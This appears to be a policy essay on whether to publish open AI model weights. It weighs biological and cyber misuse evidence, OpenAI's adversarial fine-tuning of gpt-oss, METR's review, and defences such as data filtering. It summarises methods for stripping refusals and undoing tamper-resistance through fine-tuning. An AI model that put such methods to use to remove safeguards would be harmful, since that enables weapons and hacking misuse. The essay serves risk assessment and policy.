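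In *Public Safety*, its chapter on misuse, NTIA agreed with GovAI that nobody can feasibly reverse a release. It found that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet, and it called the marginal risk of cyberattacks uncertain. It also distinguished language models, which mostly pass on existing information, from biological design tools, which can produce new information. That distinction limits what 1a3orn's substitution test can settle, because a library would not already contain a new design.

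Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that it had "relatively little insight" into future models. Like NTIA, GovAI had not asked for restrictions on existing models, so their positions were closer than the headlines suggested. They differed mainly over what to do while the evidence is unclear. NTIA would let developers keep publishing weights while the government monitors the risks, whereas GovAI would have each developer assess a highly capable model before release and be willing to withhold it.

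Since then, American politicians have worried more about China than about open weights as such. In September 2026 Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November the Trump administration was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, without imposing new restrictions. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Reuters's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

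That month, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report comparing Chinese open models with Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and removing it took years and billions of dollars. The committees warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, and their first set of recommendations is to build an American alternative. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the investigation drew partly on briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding platform Cursor. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across industry, according to Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to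 preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

This competition weakens the case for any one country acting alone on GovAI's advice. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open models are now Chinese, and argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority. If an American developer withholds its weights while a Chinese company publishes a comparable model, the world loses the American model's benefits and avoids little of the risk. Developers in both countries would have to hold back to have much effect on which models attackers can download.

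### New evidence on biological risk

In 2025 GovAI published an estimate that starts from the existing risk, as the critics had wanted. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. It begins with the number of people at different levels of scientific training, then estimates how many could make a virus, how many the authorities or other defences would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

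Righetti then supposes that AI enables 10 more in every 100 people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records made their own estimates.

| Estimate | Yearly chance of an epidemic, before and after | Expected deaths a year, before and after |
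|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% → 1.0% | 2,000 → 14,000 |
| Median of the eleven reviewers | 0.1% → 0.6% | 2,000 → 8,000 |

Expected deaths are an average over a small chance of a catastrophe and a large chance of nothing. Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure is very wide, from 1,200 to 305,000. Some of the inputs are guesses, such as the assumption that AI would double the share of science graduates who try. The estimate also assumes no further safeguards and does not compare open models with closed ones. Openness is indirectly relevant because people with the weights can remove safeguards.

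A laboratory trial can test the separate question of whether any model has reached the threshold. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), including Righetti as one of the senior authors, ran the largest public trial of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the separate filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction in a real laboratory on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

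Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave wrong answers on the step that required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. But those with AI got further on average, doing better at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62).

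This is the experiment that 1a3orn had found missing. It had an internet group, and it tested whether people could do the work as well as whether they could find the information. Its main result favours the critics, at least for the models of mid-2025. So few people finished, however, that the trial could not exclude an effect large enough to matter. The upper limit for the ratio between the two groups' success rates was also 2.62, and applying that to the internet group's rate gives

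6.6% × 2.62 ≈ 17.3%

or a rise of nearly 11 percentage points. That is slightly more than Righetti's threshold, though the two are only roughly comparable, because the participants were mostly undergraduates and made a laboratory virus instead of influenza.

The trial used closed models, but with the filters off they resembled what people can get from an open model. If open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, as Casper and colleagues report, the best open models probably matched those in the trial by the summer of 2026. The result gives some reassurance about open models up to about that date, but much less about later ones. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the danger was two to three years away, and the trial took place at the very start of that period.

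### Evidence on cyberattacks

In its 2024 report, NTIA described one case in which Llama 2 may have helped attackers obtain other people's workplace login details. The agency thought that, in the near term, open weights might add most to phishing and other ways of tricking people. It also thought hackers might not bother to rebuild their existing techniques around open models, and noted that free tools for finding software flaws were already online.

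Those judgements concern the open models of 2024, which were much weaker than today's. Kapoor and colleagues gave flaw-finding software its low rating in the same year. Leading open models now trail the best closed ones by only months in cyber capabilities, so both assessments may be out of date.

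## Whether tests before release can anticipate what users will add

GovAI wanted developers to fine-tune their own models for dangerous tasks before deciding whether to publish the weights. If such tests could show everything users might later get a model to do, publishing it would be much less risky. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough known attempt, which OpenAI made before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

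### How OpenAI attacked its own model

The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, suitable data and at least a million dollars for computing, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the behavior that earned high scores. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss this way, so the researchers could continue with the same in-house software.

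They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It soon refused almost none of them, and its scores on general tests stayed about the same. They then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity.

The biology version practised searching the web while answering questions from existing biology data sets and from experts. It also learned to spot mistakes that o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, had inserted into laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity version used a terminal with standard hacking tools and trained on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which contestants break into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. It could also search the web, except for sites that had the solutions.

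Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches "High" capability in biology when it can give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI had rated o3 below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so the researchers compared gpt-oss with it. They also used three open models from Chinese companies for comparison: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives human experts' scores on several of the tests. An 80th-percentile score is one that a fifth of the experts beat.

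| Test | Human experts | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both |
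| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Not measured | 3 points below o3 |
| Unaided attacks on five simulated networks | Not measured | 0%, the same as o3 |

The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the rest. On four further tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were released too late for SecureBio's comparison, but OpenAI found they performed nearly as well as the fine-tuned gpt-oss. OpenAI did not fine-tune these competing models for dangerous tasks, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already get from them. It concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field and would add little to the biological risk from existing open models.

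Fine-tuning barely improved the cybersecurity version. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web searches helped only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker looking for flaws in a copy of a program could make that many attempts, but somebody would probably notice them on a live system.

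### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and published its account in October 2025. OpenAI set narrow limits on the review, accepting only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether publishing the weights was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve the text. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change.

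METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which uses published laboratory procedures. METR gave this test special weight because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. OpenAI added the training on inserted errors after METR asked for material closer to ProtocolQA. It also corrected faults that had inflated scores on the test, stated more clearly what resources it assumed an attacker would have, and reported how far refusals explained low scores. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the recommendations, while METR counts eight.

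METR's main remaining criticism is that OpenAI has not published the scores at which it would rate a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance. METR describes o3 as close to High, and since the fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, it may have been close as well. Without the scores, outsiders cannot tell how much more improvement would bring it to High, so they cannot judge whether OpenAI left enough margin for improvements users would make later.

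METR also points out that the test left out users such as a biology start-up, which could retrain the model heavily for its own research and publish the resulting weights. An attacker could then build on those weights without paying for the retraining or having the skill to do it.

### What the test bounds

Wallace and colleagues call their estimate "worst-case", but a test of this kind can only set a lower bound on the worst case. An attacker with the same means as OpenAI's staff can bring the model to the same score, and another attacker may find a better method. According to the model card, its cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds. They are still reassuring about most attackers in 2025, because few had training software or staff as good as OpenAI's.

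The researchers list several things they could have done better. Their data sets were fairly small, and the hacking tasks included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolding was simple and did not use the cooperating agents or specialist programs that had improved results in other studies. They did not try to restore the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

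Attackers can work on all of this for as long as copies of the weights exist. Other people will publish better data and scaffolding for legitimate purposes, and computing will get cheaper. OpenAI could repeat the test every few months with the latest methods, but if the results were worrying, the company could only warn people and be more careful with its next release.

### Measured gains from a fixed model

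Improving a model can cost very little. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, took an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and allowed themselves eight hours on one H100, a high-end GPU. They used no stronger model and no outside information. Within that budget they compared five ways of improving the results:

- giving the model more attempts at each task
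- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its own instructions after a failure
- fine-tuning it on its own successful solutions
- having it redesign the scaffolding's workflow

On puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students, they raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to where it started. A model that had solved 10 puzzles would then solve at least 14. Even at $4 an hour, twice the rental price in GovAI's 2023 example, the computing would cost

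8 hours × $4 = $32

OpenAI spent far more effort on gpt-oss and gained much less in cybersecurity. One likely reason is that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools, which left less to improve. OpenAI also counted a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded in any of 12 attempts, so its starting score already included much of the benefit of trying again. A developer should therefore expect users to exceed its test results by more if it did little to improve the model before testing it.

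Closed models released later can also make an older open model more capable. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that fine-tuning an open model on a frontier model's outputs closed about 40% of the gap between them on hazardous chemistry tasks, and that the gain was larger when the frontier model was more capable. Tests before release can't measure how much an open model would gain from frontier models that don't exist yet.

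These studies measured performance on puzzles and written answers, which are easier than real attacks. They show that a fixed set of weights can become noticeably more capable after release, but not that anyone has made a harmless model dangerous.

### Removing knowledge before release

Since no test can cover every later improvement, a developer might instead try to make the model harder to improve in dangerous ways. Several research groups have tried this with a final round of training, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (each a small adjustment of the weights) usually undo the protection. More recent defences have not solved the problem, according to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026).

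Filtering the training data, as Stability AI did for later versions of Stable Diffusion, keeps the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and removing documents related to biological threats from the data for some of them. A keyword search flagged 8% to 9% of all documents. The strictest filter removed everything flagged, while another used a small model to keep some of the harmless documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

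The filtered models did no better than guessing on questions about weapons-related biology when they could not compare a list of possible answers. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on the subject. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as the best earlier defences had lasted. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the other defences.

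That attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so a determined person could keep going at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues concede this but suggest that good data may be harder to get than computing time. The fairly harmless documents they used came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its data sets and tests. Getting text on real weapons would take more specialised expertise, though nobody has measured how much of it an attack would need.

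Users could get around the filter more easily with tools. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models answered well. Connecting a model to a search engine could have the same effect. O'Brien and colleagues note that people with a search engine like this could read the passage themselves, so the model might add little, though this is less convincing for a model capable enough to tutor them.

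The researchers also tried circuit breaking, which is extra training that disrupts how a model processes a dangerous subject. It stopped the models from using the supplied passages. But every defence they tested, including filtering combined with circuit breaking, failed when they both fine-tuned the models and supplied the passages.

The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, so it does not show how well filtering would limit a much stronger model that can plan laboratory work. Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology data sets roughly in half, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without the same cuts.

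Filtering also works better against biological dangers than against hacking. Dangerous biology depends partly on specialised facts that appear in a small share of documents. Hacking depends much more on programming skill and persistence, which a developer could hardly filter out without spoiling the model for ordinary users. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it lacked general abilities like these. Filtering is the most durable safeguard so far, but it therefore helps least with cybersecurity, where closed models have recently improved very fast.

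### What a lag of some months allows

In August 2025, none of the models OpenAI tested could break into any of its five simulated networks, four of which it rated as easy. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a small simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute, which built the network, estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

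On 1 December, the AI Security Institute published the results of a much harder test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The new network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the test does not show that it could break into a well-guarded company. The institute had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, which OpenAI's customers cannot do but anyone with the weights of a similar open model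 could.

The Decoder reports that the institute now puts open models' lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated this lag at six to seven months. For general capabilities, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Estimates also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for a public test, so the private results may be more realistic.

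If the AI Security Institute's estimate still held, open models would match the Astra models between about April and July 2027, counting from the December test. This projection is rough, and the institute warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat closed models' most recent jumps. In a joint British and American test described by Aspen Digital, the open model Kimi K3 did better than an earlier open model but significantly worse than the latest closed models.

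A developer that waits can use these months to try out, on its own unpublished model, the new tools and training methods that people are inventing for closed models of similar ability. Defenders can also use the closed models to find and repair flaws in their systems. But people can go on improving an open model for much longer than these months. They have had the weights of gpt-oss for 16 months, more than twice the longest lag in the institute's latest estimate.

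A few months may be enough to patch a software flaw, but preparing for an engineered virus, for example by building more capacity to make vaccines, can take years.
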